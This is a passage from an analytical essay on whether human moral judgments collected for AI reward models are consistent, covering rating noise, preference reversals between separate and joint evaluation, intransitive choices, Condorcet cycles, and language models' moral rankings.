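The simplest method used software to find similar prompts and counted how often the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 36 percent of cases in PluriHarms. The figure for PRISM is unclear, since the main analysis gives 20 percent and a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 55 percent. The PluriHarms figure includes pairs of prompts that deserve different ratings, such as two stories about cruelty to a cat, one far more graphic than the other.

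A stricter test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing automatic shutdown. Any plausible cutoff would turn those two ratings into different verdicts. But the test used only three pairs, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

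In PRISM, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is weak evidence about moral judgment, because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. The team examined 44 large inconsistencies on identical material. Only four involved contested values, and the team attributed none of those to the lack of a real opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues' main result comes from a third measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because it means that the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

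They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half of that gap.

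To classify each prompt, the team repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent annotators changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and using only the less consistent ones changed 11. The 18.6 percent seems to come from adding the two. Even 11 percent would matter in a safety dataset, although PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, whose classifications are the easiest to change.

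The third measure also has a flaw that matters for moral judgment, because the prompts within a theme can range from innocent to appalling. Someone who rates five prompts about self-harm at 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 because they differ in danger will look inconsistent, while someone who gives all five 90 because the subject is alarming will look very consistent. This could partly explain why consistent annotators rated content as more harmful. Filtering by this ratio might also remove some of the most discerning annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

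None of this shows that comparisons are more stable, because the study tested only ratings. People who make up their minds on the spot when rating will also do so when comparing.

### From a rating to a verdict

A harm rating of 70 becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. The PluriHarms annotators saw an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with trafficking children for 100. They saw no example of the point where a prompt becomes unacceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the cutoff of 50, and nobody asked the annotators whether they agreed with it.

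Developers could estimate each annotator's threshold by asking for a plain verdict as well as a rating on some of the responses. The lenient annotator in the example of the will might permit B, rated 70, and forbid C, rated 40. A new letter rated 80 would then be acceptable to that annotator, and one rated 55 would be uncertain. Annotators can use the scale differently from one another as long as each uses it consistently, which developers can check by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation project.

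Repetition won't reveal an annotator who consistently answers a different question, such as whether a letter is illegal rather than whether it is wrong. Asking for a verdict directly has the same weakness, but at least we don't have to guess what a number means. Without that direct question, a rating is evidence about a person's verdict, and sometimes good evidence, but we shouldn't treat it as the verdict itself.

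Averaging ratings across people makes the problem worse. Suppose the strict annotator meant "forbidden" by rating letter B 40, and the lenient annotator meant "permissible" by rating it 70. The average is 55, so B counts as acceptable under a cutoff of 50, and the averaged data no longer show that the annotators disagreed.

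## Do people reach the same moral judgment when acts are seen alone and together?

Seeing a second response on the screen can change how an annotator rates the first. This matters when a developer collects verdicts one at a time and pairs them later, because the developer assumes that someone who called one response acceptable and another unacceptable would also have preferred the first if shown both. This assumes procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ordering.

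Psychologists have long known that when money is involved, people's preferences can reverse depending on how they are asked. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) traces the research to experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose participants chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

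### Killing one person to save five or a hundred

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants, that looked for the same pattern in moral judgment. Participants read about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone kills one person to save others. In one version of each dilemma, the killer used direct, gruesome violence and saved 100 people. In the other, the killer acted indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saved 5, so each act was better in one respect.

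Two of the studies assigned people to rate only direct killings, only indirect ones, or both versions on the same page. The first two groups made separate evaluations and the third made joint evaluations. The team's conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives the average ratings, where a higher number means people judged the killing more morally right.

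| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Seen together | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The order reversed in joint evaluation, but the gap was only 0.09 points, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 3. The significance test (p = .010) compares this gap with the one in separate evaluation, so it is good evidence that the 1.19-point disadvantage of direct killing shrank, but weak evidence that people who saw both acts thought direct killing was better. A further study found a reversal when the same people made both kinds of evaluation.

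Most of the change came from indirect killing, the less violent act. Its average rating fell by 0.82 points when people saw the two acts together, while the rating for direct killing rose by 0.46. If a developer had set the cutoff for acceptability at 1, the average rating of indirect killing would have passed when people saw it alone and failed when they saw it beside direct killing. So seeing an alternative can change the verdict a rating implies, even when the annotator rates only one act.

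### Filling in the blank

The other three studies showed people both acts and varied the task. Some participants chose which act was more morally right, some rated each act, and others did a matching task, filling in a missing number of lives to make the two acts equally right. For example, someone might answer that directly killing one person to save 20 would be as right as indirectly killing one to save 5. That answer counts as a preference for the direct killing that saves 100 over the indirect killing that saves 5, because saving 100 would be better than saving 20.

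The table shows how often participants favored direct killing, averaged over the six dilemmas.

| Study | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | – | 92% |
| 4 | – | 53% | 93% |
| 5 | 54% | 52% | 86% |

In Study 5, students did the matching task in one session and either chose or rated in another, about two weeks apart. Choosing and rating gave almost the same results, but matching gave very different ones. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert the 54 percent from choices into a score gap of 0.16 and the 86 percent from matching into a gap of 1.8, more than ten times as large.

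Lemli and Landy point out that earlier experiments usually showed people both options when they chose but only one at a time when they rated, so an apparent effect of rating could have come from hiding the alternative. NVIDIA's annotators saw both responses while rating them for helpfulness, which may be one reason their ratings and preferences agreed so closely.

A common explanation for the effect of matching is that it makes people trade one quantity against another, while choosing and rating let them decide based on a vivid feature, such as the violence. But a matching question also assumes that some number of lives would make up for the violence. Someone who thinks no number could has to give either an absurd figure or one they don't believe, so matching is poorly suited to measuring prohibitions.

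### Do verdicts change too?

The order of two acts can reverse without either verdict changing, since both acts may be forbidden throughout. Another experiment on Landy and colleagues' poster comes closer to testing verdicts. Some participants judged whether it was morally right to kill one person directly to save 50, and they said yes in an average of 4.0 out of six dilemmas. Others said how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right, and their answers implied that 50 was enough in an average of 5.6 of the six. Neither group saw an alternative act, so presenting an act alone doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. The experiment had only 100 participants, and the published paper's abstract doesn't mention it.

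Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues used the same pairs of killings with the three traditional verdicts in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, a 2024 conference poster. They first ran pretests with 244 people to find a question whose answers tracked categorical judgments. They then asked 115 others how strongly they believed that each act was forbidden, permissible or required. Preferences between the acts reversed between tasks for all three verdicts, and answers in the matching task were more utilitarian, giving more weight to the number of lives saved.

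A person can believe that two killings are both forbidden and be more strongly convinced about one of them, so the poster's result isn't direct evidence that verdicts depend on the task. The experiment also compared only matching, choosing and rating, so it isn't evidence about separate and joint evaluation.

### Funding cancer treatment

Lemli and Landy studied medical decisions instead of killing. They made up a cancer and nine pairs of programs for treating it. One program in each pair saved a larger share of patients, and the other relieved a painful or distressing symptom. Participants judged which program was more ethical to fund.

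Online participants favored the program that saved more lives in 57 percent of choices, 62 percent of ratings and 85 percent of matching answers. Students who did two tasks at least 13 days apart favored it 44 percent of the time when choosing or rating and 59 percent when matching, so their majority view reversed.

Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. Depending on the pair of programs, 40 to 51 percent of their answers favored different programs in the two sessions. Changes in the predicted direction exceeded changes in the opposite direction by only 4 to 19 percentage points. Much of the inconsistency may therefore be ordinary wavering, which might also have appeared if the students had done the same task twice.

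The agreement between choice and rating also depends on how the researchers counted. They excluded ties, which people could easily report when rating but could not report when choosing. The count therefore leaves out cases where annotators thought two acts were equally wrong.

The last study compared ratings of programs shown in pairs with ratings of programs shown one after another, as in ordinary annotation, where a person works through a queue of single responses. When people saw the programs in pairs, those that saved more lives averaged about 6.6 on a nine-point scale, against 5.5 for those that relieved symptoms. When people saw them one at a time, there was no significant difference. People judged every program at least somewhat ethical in both conditions, so the presentation changed the ranking but not the verdicts.

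The paper's abstract reports 500 participants, but the analyses included only 413. About two in five online participants in the first study and half of those in the last failed a comprehension check, in which one program both saved far more lives and relieved a symptom. Including everyone did not change the main result of the last study, but a failure rate this high suggests that moral labels bought from online workers may often come from people who misunderstood the question.

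### Two trolleys at once

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railcar is about to kill several workers. In the "divert" version, flipping a switch sends the railcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the "drop" version, the switch opens a trapdoor that drops a man in front of the railcar, killing him but saving five.

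In the first experiment, 75.5 percent of people who saw only the divert version would flip the switch, as would 41 percent of those who saw only the drop version. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to flip only one switch. In that group, 45 percent would drop the man, 18 percent would divert the railcar and 37 percent would do neither.

A second experiment asked people what they would do, or should do, if their first choice were unavailable. Most of those who had refused to act chose to drop the man. With their second choices counted, 65 percent favored dropping him and about a third favored diverting. In a third experiment, people rated the morality of the acts. Rated alone, diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping scored 5.0, but people who compared the two directly leaned slightly toward dropping, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

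The separate and joint questions were not equivalent here, which makes this reversal hard to compare with the apparently much weaker one in Landy and colleagues' joint evaluations. When people saw the divert version alone, diverting the railcar meant that one person died and three lived. When they faced both emergencies, diverting also meant leaving five other people to die, for a total of six deaths, compared with four if they dropped the man. Someone could consistently approve of diverting in the first case and reject it in the second. Landy and colleagues' test is cleaner because people rated two dilemmas on one page without having to choose between the rescues.

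Barak-Corren and colleagues also conclude that joint evaluation can polarize people, with some accepting harm whenever it saves more lives and others refusing all harmful action. The conclusion about refusal is less secure. When people saw each version alone, 24.5 percent refused to divert and 59 percent refused to drop the man. In the joint condition, 37 percent refused to act, which is more than the first figure but less than the second.

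### Correction or distortion?

If people judge acts differently when they see them together, we might think that the joint judgment corrects the separate ones. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, attributes many reversals to "evaluability", meaning that people neglect features that are hard to assess in isolation. Gruesome violence seems terrible without any comparison, but a person who reads only about killings that save 100 people has nothing to compare that number with. If the person also reads about a killing that saves 5, the difference of 95 lives is hard to ignore.

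Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, argue that moral and legal judgments made in isolation form a pattern that the same people would reject if they saw it whole. This criticism is serious because it relies on people's own standards and not on any moral theory.

In his reply, *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, the legal scholar Mark Kelman accepts that people evaluate an outcome differently depending on what else they have in view, but questions whether coherence is so important. Joint evaluation can also mislead, because it encourages people to look for differences that are easy to compare, such as 100 against 5. Someone who believes that direct violence against an innocent person is wrong whatever it achieves would say that the comparison distracted participants from what mattered.

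The trolley experiments raise the same problem. Many philosophers defend a distinction between harm intended as a means and harm that is only foreseen, which would make dropping the man worse than diverting the railcar. Barak-Corren and colleagues argue that this distinction has less influence when people judge the acts together, because people find it hard to put into words but can easily state a rule such as "save the most lives" or "do no harm". The researchers attribute this to deliberation. But a principle can be correct even if it is hard to state, so the loss is an improvement only if the distinction was mistaken.

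*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, avoids some of this dispute by using five pairs of cases that its researchers considered morally equivalent. In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged each case on a six-point scale and later judged them all again. In the first round, they gave the two cases in a pair different answers 62 percent of the time, counting even one-point differences. The average difference was about one point.

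| Second round | Average reduction in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 38% | 52% |
| One screen, with a prompt to check for consistency | 48% | 51% |

Showing people the cases together clearly made their judgments more consistent, though people who saw the cases separately again also became more consistent. The further gain from the prompt was not statistically significant. Many inconsistencies remained even after people had openly recognized them.

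This is the best evidence here for the view that joint evaluation corrects judgments, but it applies only where we already agree that two cases deserve the same verdict. People disagree about whether direct and indirect killing do. People can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, since they can remove an inconsistency by changing the answer that was right. It seems reasonable to trust joint evaluation more when it draws attention to something people had overlooked that plainly matters, and less when it makes a principled objection easier to forget. Sunstein leaves open whether either mode is reliable.

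### Labels collected alone and paired later

Suppose a developer has only the separate-evaluation ratings from Landy and colleagues' poster, and pairs a random rating of a direct killing with a random rating of an indirect one. A rough estimate from the poster's averages, assuming the ratings are roughly normally distributed, is that the indirect killing gets the higher rating about 62 percent of the time, so it becomes the "chosen" item in most pairs. But people who saw both acts and chose between them picked the indirect killing only 40 to 46 percent of the time.

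If the developer combined equal numbers of pairs from the two sources, the indirect killing would be preferred in 51 to 54 percent of them. A Bradley-Terry model would give the two acts nearly equal scores. Those scores would misrepresent the people who rated the acts alone, who thought the indirect killing was clearly better. Pairs from the two sources would look the same in the dataset unless someone had recorded how each was made.

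This calculation is about human judgments, so we can't infer from it how a trained reward model would behave. The experiments also used pairs designed to produce conflict, with each option better in one respect. Annotators may rank an honest letter to the aunt above a plan to deceive her whether they see the two separately or together. The ranking is more likely to change when a worse method serves a better end. Suppose one letter is honest but unlikely to protect the aunt from the cousin's pressure, and another protects her with a small lie. An annotator who sees only the second letter may focus on the lie, but may give more weight to the aunt's safety after seeing both.

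If every label were collected jointly, the verdict on a letter would depend partly on which other letter was shown beside it, so the problem would remain. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time, and adding more options may bring further effects. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) studies attraction effects, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

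Whether to collect separate or side-by-side judgments depends partly on how the labels will be used. Verdicts on single responses suit a monitor, and side-by-side judgments suit a system that picks the best of several drafts, though labels that fit their use can still be morally wrong.

Developers can also measure the problem in their own data by having some annotators judge two responses separately and later together, then counting how often the ranking changes. A second group should judge the responses separately both times, because people change some of their answers when asked again.

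## Are moral comparisons transitive?

Even if annotators see both responses, their answers may not form a ranking. Someone might prefer the honest letter to the flattering one, the flattering one to the threat, and the threat to the honest letter, a cycle that violates transitivity. If the preferred response must always have the higher score, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because each letter would need a higher score than itself. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore has to treat every cycle as noise.

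### Testing choices that vary

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single inconsistent set of three answers is weak evidence of intransitive preferences. Researchers instead measure how often a person chooses each option and test those rates against one of several conditions for transitivity.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time. This fits a person who has one ranking and makes mistakes on less than half of the choices for any pair.
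- Strong stochastic transitivity: the rate for A over C must also be at least as high as the higher of the other two rates.
- Random utility: the person always has a transitive ranking, but it may change from one moment to the next. The rate for A over B is the share of the time that A ranks above B.

Random utility models let the ranking change freely, but they limit how the rates for different pairs can combine. If A ranks above B 90 percent of the time and B above C 90 percent of the time, both hold at least 80 percent of the time, so A must rank above C at least that often. In general, the rate for A over B plus the rate for B over C, minus the rate for A over C, cannot exceed 1.

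The Bradley-Terry model, in which odds multiply along a chain, satisfies all three conditions, but rates can satisfy all three without fitting the model. The first row of the table is an example from *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011). The last column gives the rate for A over C that the Bradley-Terry model requires.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Random utility | Bradley-Terry needs |
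|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Pass | Fail | Fail | 98.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fail | Fail | Pass | 69.2% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | Pass | Pass | Pass | 90% |

The strong condition is the closest of the three to what a single score implies. It is equivalent to requiring that if A beats C more often than B does, A also beats every other option more often than B does. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review of preference research that found little evidence against the weak condition but plenty against the strong one. Every violation of the strong condition also violates the Bradley-Terry model.

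### Did Tversky find cycles or noise?

The best-known evidence of cycles is from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky. It used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and choose the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles would be too large to ignore, so the same people would choose the safer one, completing a cycle.

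Eighteen students took a pretest, and the eight who showed this pattern then compared every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated the weak condition by more than chance could explain. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the statistical test. After they corrected it, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still reported Tversky's result as a demonstration of intransitivity or irrational choice.

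They also argue that a real violation of the weak condition wouldn't prove that anyone's preferences were cyclic. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer. Ranking places by distance can't produce a cycle on any one day, but over the term the professor chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

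The criticism doesn't explain all the cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed Tversky's data with newer methods and found significant violations of the weak condition for three of the eight participants. The evidence against random utility was also strong for these three, so changing preferences don't explain their choices well. Across four later studies with the same kind of gambles, more than a fifth of participants made choices that were strong evidence against the weak condition.

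Researchers disagree on whether Tversky's result replicates. Ranyard and colleagues list several successful replications, while *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts did not reproduce the pattern. Crude measures probably exaggerate how common intransitivity is. In a study of 30 people choosing between gambles, a simple index classified 18 as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, tested the same data against formal models. Models that allow intransitivity fit best for seven people, transitive models fit best for 14, and the evidence for the other nine was inconclusive.

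### Twenty-eight people judging wrongs

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to moral preferences, testing each of 28 people's choices against three models. The weak utility model, which corresponds to the weak condition, assumes one ranking with errors. The general random utility model allows the ranking to change. Everyone's choices were consistent with both of these models. The third model, which assumes one ranking and allows very few errors, performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison favored random utility overall.

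This is good evidence for transitivity, because most possible patterns of choice would be intransitive. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), who adapted the study for language models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give the numbers for seven moral principles. Seven principles form 21 pairs, which allow 2,097,152 patterns of winners, and only 5,040 of these, or 0.24 percent, are transitive.

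But the result doesn't establish the Bradley-Terry model, which is only one of many random utility models. A person with rates of 75, 75 and 80 percent would pass both tests that all 28 people passed, but break Bradley-Terry's rule that odds multiply. The low-error model's failure isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry either, because Bradley-Terry allows frequent disagreement about options with similar scores.

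Reward models usually learn from many people at once, which creates a further problem because pooled choices can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each person's choices follow it. This can happen when people differ, and the study found extreme differences between individuals. Suppose one annotator chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and is evenly divided between B and C, while another is evenly divided between A and B and chooses B over C 90 percent of the time. Both choose A over C 90 percent of the time, as the model requires. In their pooled data, A is chosen over B 70 percent of the time, and so is B over C. From those rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A is chosen over C 84 percent of the time, but the actual rate is 90 percent.

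### Coherent and incoherent trade-offs

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) looked for consistency in harder choices. Its 1,745 participants considered a dilemma about a country certain to win a war. Bombing enemy civilians would end the war sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Each person saw 21 versions, with different numbers of lives at stake, and picked the outcome that felt morally right from two to seven options. They then answered all 21 again after being told either that the civilians had supported the war or that the soldiers had volunteered.

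The test was the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choices that imply both that one outcome is better than another and that it is no better. For example, suppose that in one version a person spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers when they could have saved 7 million soldiers and no civilians. In another version, they save 6 million soldiers and no civilians when they could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers. The first choice implies that 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers are worth more than 7 million soldiers, and therefore more than 6 million. The second implies the opposite, since the person chose 6 million soldiers over 1 million civilians and even more soldiers than the 3 million in the first choice.

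Depending on the background, between 71 and 78 percent of participants never violated the axiom. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to the same version, and at most 1 percent of them had no violations. Someone who always spares every civilian can't violate the axiom, so the participants who chose compromises are the most informative, and between 58 and 64 percent of them had no violations.

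This coherence held within each background story, but the relative weight of civilians' and soldiers' lives changed between stories. When neither group was willing, a function fitted to the average answers gave civilians a weight of 0.61 and soldiers 0.39. When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rose to 0.80. A reward model could account for this change because it reads the prompt as well as the response. Consistency was easier in this dilemma because both values were expressed as numbers of lives, which isn't possible in many moral conflicts.

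People were less coherent in a health care experiment. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) asked people which of two groups of patients a health service should treat, and analyzed the answers of 79 of them. Gains were measured on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to perfect health. The table shows three of the options.

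| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health without treatment | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gain per patient | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Number of patients | 48 | 27 | 19 |
| Total gain | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.47 |

C helps the worst-off patients and produces the largest total gain, so the standard theories of distributive justice rank C above B and B above A. But a person comparing A with B may judge the gains similar and choose A because it helps noticeably more patients. The same reasoning favors B over C. The difference in gains is easier to see between A and C, and the person may choose C because its patients are worse off. Ignoring a dimension on which options look alike is a shortcut that Voorhoeve and colleagues call the similarity heuristic.

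It best described 41.8 percent of the participants. Across all five such options, 35.4 percent of participants (28 people) made cyclic choices of the kind the heuristic predicts, 5.1 percent (four people) made other cyclic choices, and 59.5 percent made none. Random slips alone should have produced the two kinds of cycle about equally often, so the difference is good evidence of a systematic cause. It doesn't rule out random utility, because each person saw each pair only three times, and someone whose ranking changed between rounds could have produced the same majorities.

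How the options were presented may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Guzmán and colleagues usually offered a range of compromises, while Voorhoeve and colleagues offered two options at a time, which makes it natural to compare them one dimension at a time. If so, pairwise comparison creates some of the cycles it records. Neither study tests this, and Voorhoeve and colleagues deliberately used options that would look alike.

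Voorhoeve and colleagues recommend avoiding such pairs when trying to learn people's considered values. This is hard to combine with Sun and colleagues' advice to have annotators compare responses close in value, because the total gains from A and B differ by only about 1 percent.

### Consistent people can form a cyclic majority

A dataset can contain cycles even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose the aunt made her will under pressure from the cousin, and three annotators rank three ways for the chatbot to respond.

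| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Help protect her | Suggest a lawyer | Decline to interfere |
| Second | Suggest a lawyer | Decline to interfere | Help protect her |
| Third | Decline to interfere | Help protect her | Suggest a lawyer |

Two of the three annotators prefer protecting her to suggesting a lawyer, two prefer suggesting a lawyer to declining, and two prefer declining to protecting her. This is Condorcet's paradox. The professor's meetings have the same structure, with days in place of annotators. If the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, as if the annotators had no preferences.

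The health experiment produced a majority cycle. Of the participants, 58.2 percent chose A over B, 54.4 percent chose B over C, and 58.2 percent chose C over A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices would rank C first and B last, but would predict no win rate above 53 percent.

These three percentages satisfy the random utility condition, so a group of people with transitive preferences could have produced them. But Voorhoeve and colleagues analyzed each person's choices separately and found that about two in five people made cyclic choices. A developer whose dataset doesn't record who made each comparison can't do this analysis, and so can't tell a group of consistent people who disagree from a group of inconsistent people.

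### Language models ranking wrongs

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, so the models' own consistency matters too. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. The pairs came from six sets, ranging from the most severe wrongs to the least. Each set contained one violation of each of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

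The researchers could directly read the probability that a model would answer "1" or "2", so they didn't have to repeat the questions. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed. A set passes the high-certainty test if the model follows a single ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair.

| Model | Weak | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
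| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

All five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the transitivity violations in 26 of 30 cases. In the most severe set, Grok originally ranked a man keeping his wife from leaving home as the worst wrong and a US ambassador joking about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. With the order reversed, the two swapped places.

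Several of the other reversed rankings are also close to mirror images of the originals. The models may have reacted strongly to position, or the swapped labels may have been matched to the wrong situations. The published rankings don't show which happened. A matching error would affect the 26 cases and any average across the two orders, but not the counts in the table, because a ranking turned upside down is still transitive.

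Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. On these averages, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests, including Gemini, which had failed the random utility test on all 12 sets. All four ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people in the human study did. Severity may explain part of this agreement, since human raters had judged the physical harms worse than the acts of disloyalty in every set.

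Averaging over the order in which options appear can make inconsistent choices look consistent. Suppose that with one order, a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. With the order reversed, it always picks C over B and B over A, and again splits evenly between A and C. Each set of choices violates random utility. Their average is 50 percent for every pair, which satisfies random utility and even fits the Bradley-Terry model, with three equal scores.

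If every set of rates satisfies random utility, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. But averaging can break the weak condition even when every set satisfies it. Suppose a model's rates for A over B, B over C and A over C are 90, 60 and 90 percent in one set and 20, 90 and 0 percent in another. The majority preferences in each set follow a single ranking, but the averages of 55, 75 and 45 percent form a cycle.

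Wasson and colleagues report that the averaged rankings for DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from separate sets. They report the same for GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth set, in both orders. Their general warning about combining responses still holds, and it also applies to the human study, which they cite as an example of the practice. Statistical tests of human choices also allow for sampling error, whereas even a tiny violation counts against a model whose exact probabilities are known. So we can't conclude that people are more consistent than language models just because all 28 people passed the random utility test and only 13 of the 60 sets did.

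### What developers do about cycles

Most preference datasets can't reveal a cycle, because finding one takes at least three comparisons among responses to the same prompt, and most responses appear in only one comparison. InstructGPT's contractors did judge several responses to each prompt, but they had to rank them from best to worst, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The absence of cycles in such data is therefore not evidence that people's comparisons are transitive.

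One common response to inconsistent data is to filter it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. They first had human annotators and language models label a smaller set, which grew to about a million pairs, and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the language models' labels. They then used that reward model to help screen the remaining tens of millions. If it predicted a pair's existing label with high confidence, they kept the pair without relabeling it, and they used automated checks to decide what to do with others. They trained eight reward models on the resulting data using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the best outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

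This screening compares each pair with a reward model's scores instead of looking for cycles among the pairs. But scores can't match every comparison in a cycle, so there will always be at least one where the preferred response doesn't score clearly higher. Removing or relabeling that comparison improves the data if the cycle came from a careless click, but hides real disagreement if it came from annotators with different moral priorities. We can't tell from high benchmark scores which happened more often, because a benchmark built from comparisons measures agreement with its makers' labels.

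When a cycle comes from pooling the choices of people who are each consistent, a developer can record who made each comparison and fit separate scores for each person or group. This requires far more comparisons per person than most datasets have, and it wouldn't help with people whose own choices are cyclic.

A developer can also model the cycle itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the reward model with a preference model that compares two responses and predicts which one people would choose. It doesn't give either response a fixed score, so it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training then aims for a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In a cycle, no single response meets that standard, so the equilibrium policy chooses among them at random, with probabilities set to meet it. But a preference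 model can't evaluate a response without another one to compare it with, so it is of little use to a monitor.

Representing a cycle accurately doesn't make the resulting behavior better. Suppose annotators prefer the honest letter to the threat 99 percent of the time and the flattering letter to the honest one 55 percent of the time, but prefer the threat to the flattering letter 60 percent of the time because the threat is at least frank. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium policy sends the flattering letter about 77 percent of the time, the honest letter 16 percent and the threat 8 percent. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons can't represent the cycle, but it ranks the honest letter first and the threat last.

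## What does a forced choice record when neither option is better?

An annotator may have no preference between two responses, but a forced choice will still produce a winner. For example, an annotator may have no preference between helping the user undo the cousin's pressure on the aunt (Protect) and staying out of it to respect the aunt's independence (Decline).

### Ways to have no preference

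An annotator might be unable to name a better response for several reasons:

- Equality: the two responses are exactly as good as each other, like two copies of the same letter.
- Indifference: the annotator doesn't care which one the chatbot gives. This is an attitude, whereas equality is a fact about the responses.
- Ignorance: one response is better, but the annotator can't tell which, perhaps because it depends on what the aunt really wants.
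- Incomparability: neither response is better, and they are not equally good either.
- Parity: neither is better and they are not equally good, but we can still compare them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed parity in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but their work is so different that "equally creative" sounds wrong too. Chang also gives a moral example of a hard comparison, between a duty to keep promises and a requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain. Parity is a kind of incomparability in the broad sense used in the list, but Chang reserves "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation of value.

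### The small-improvement argument

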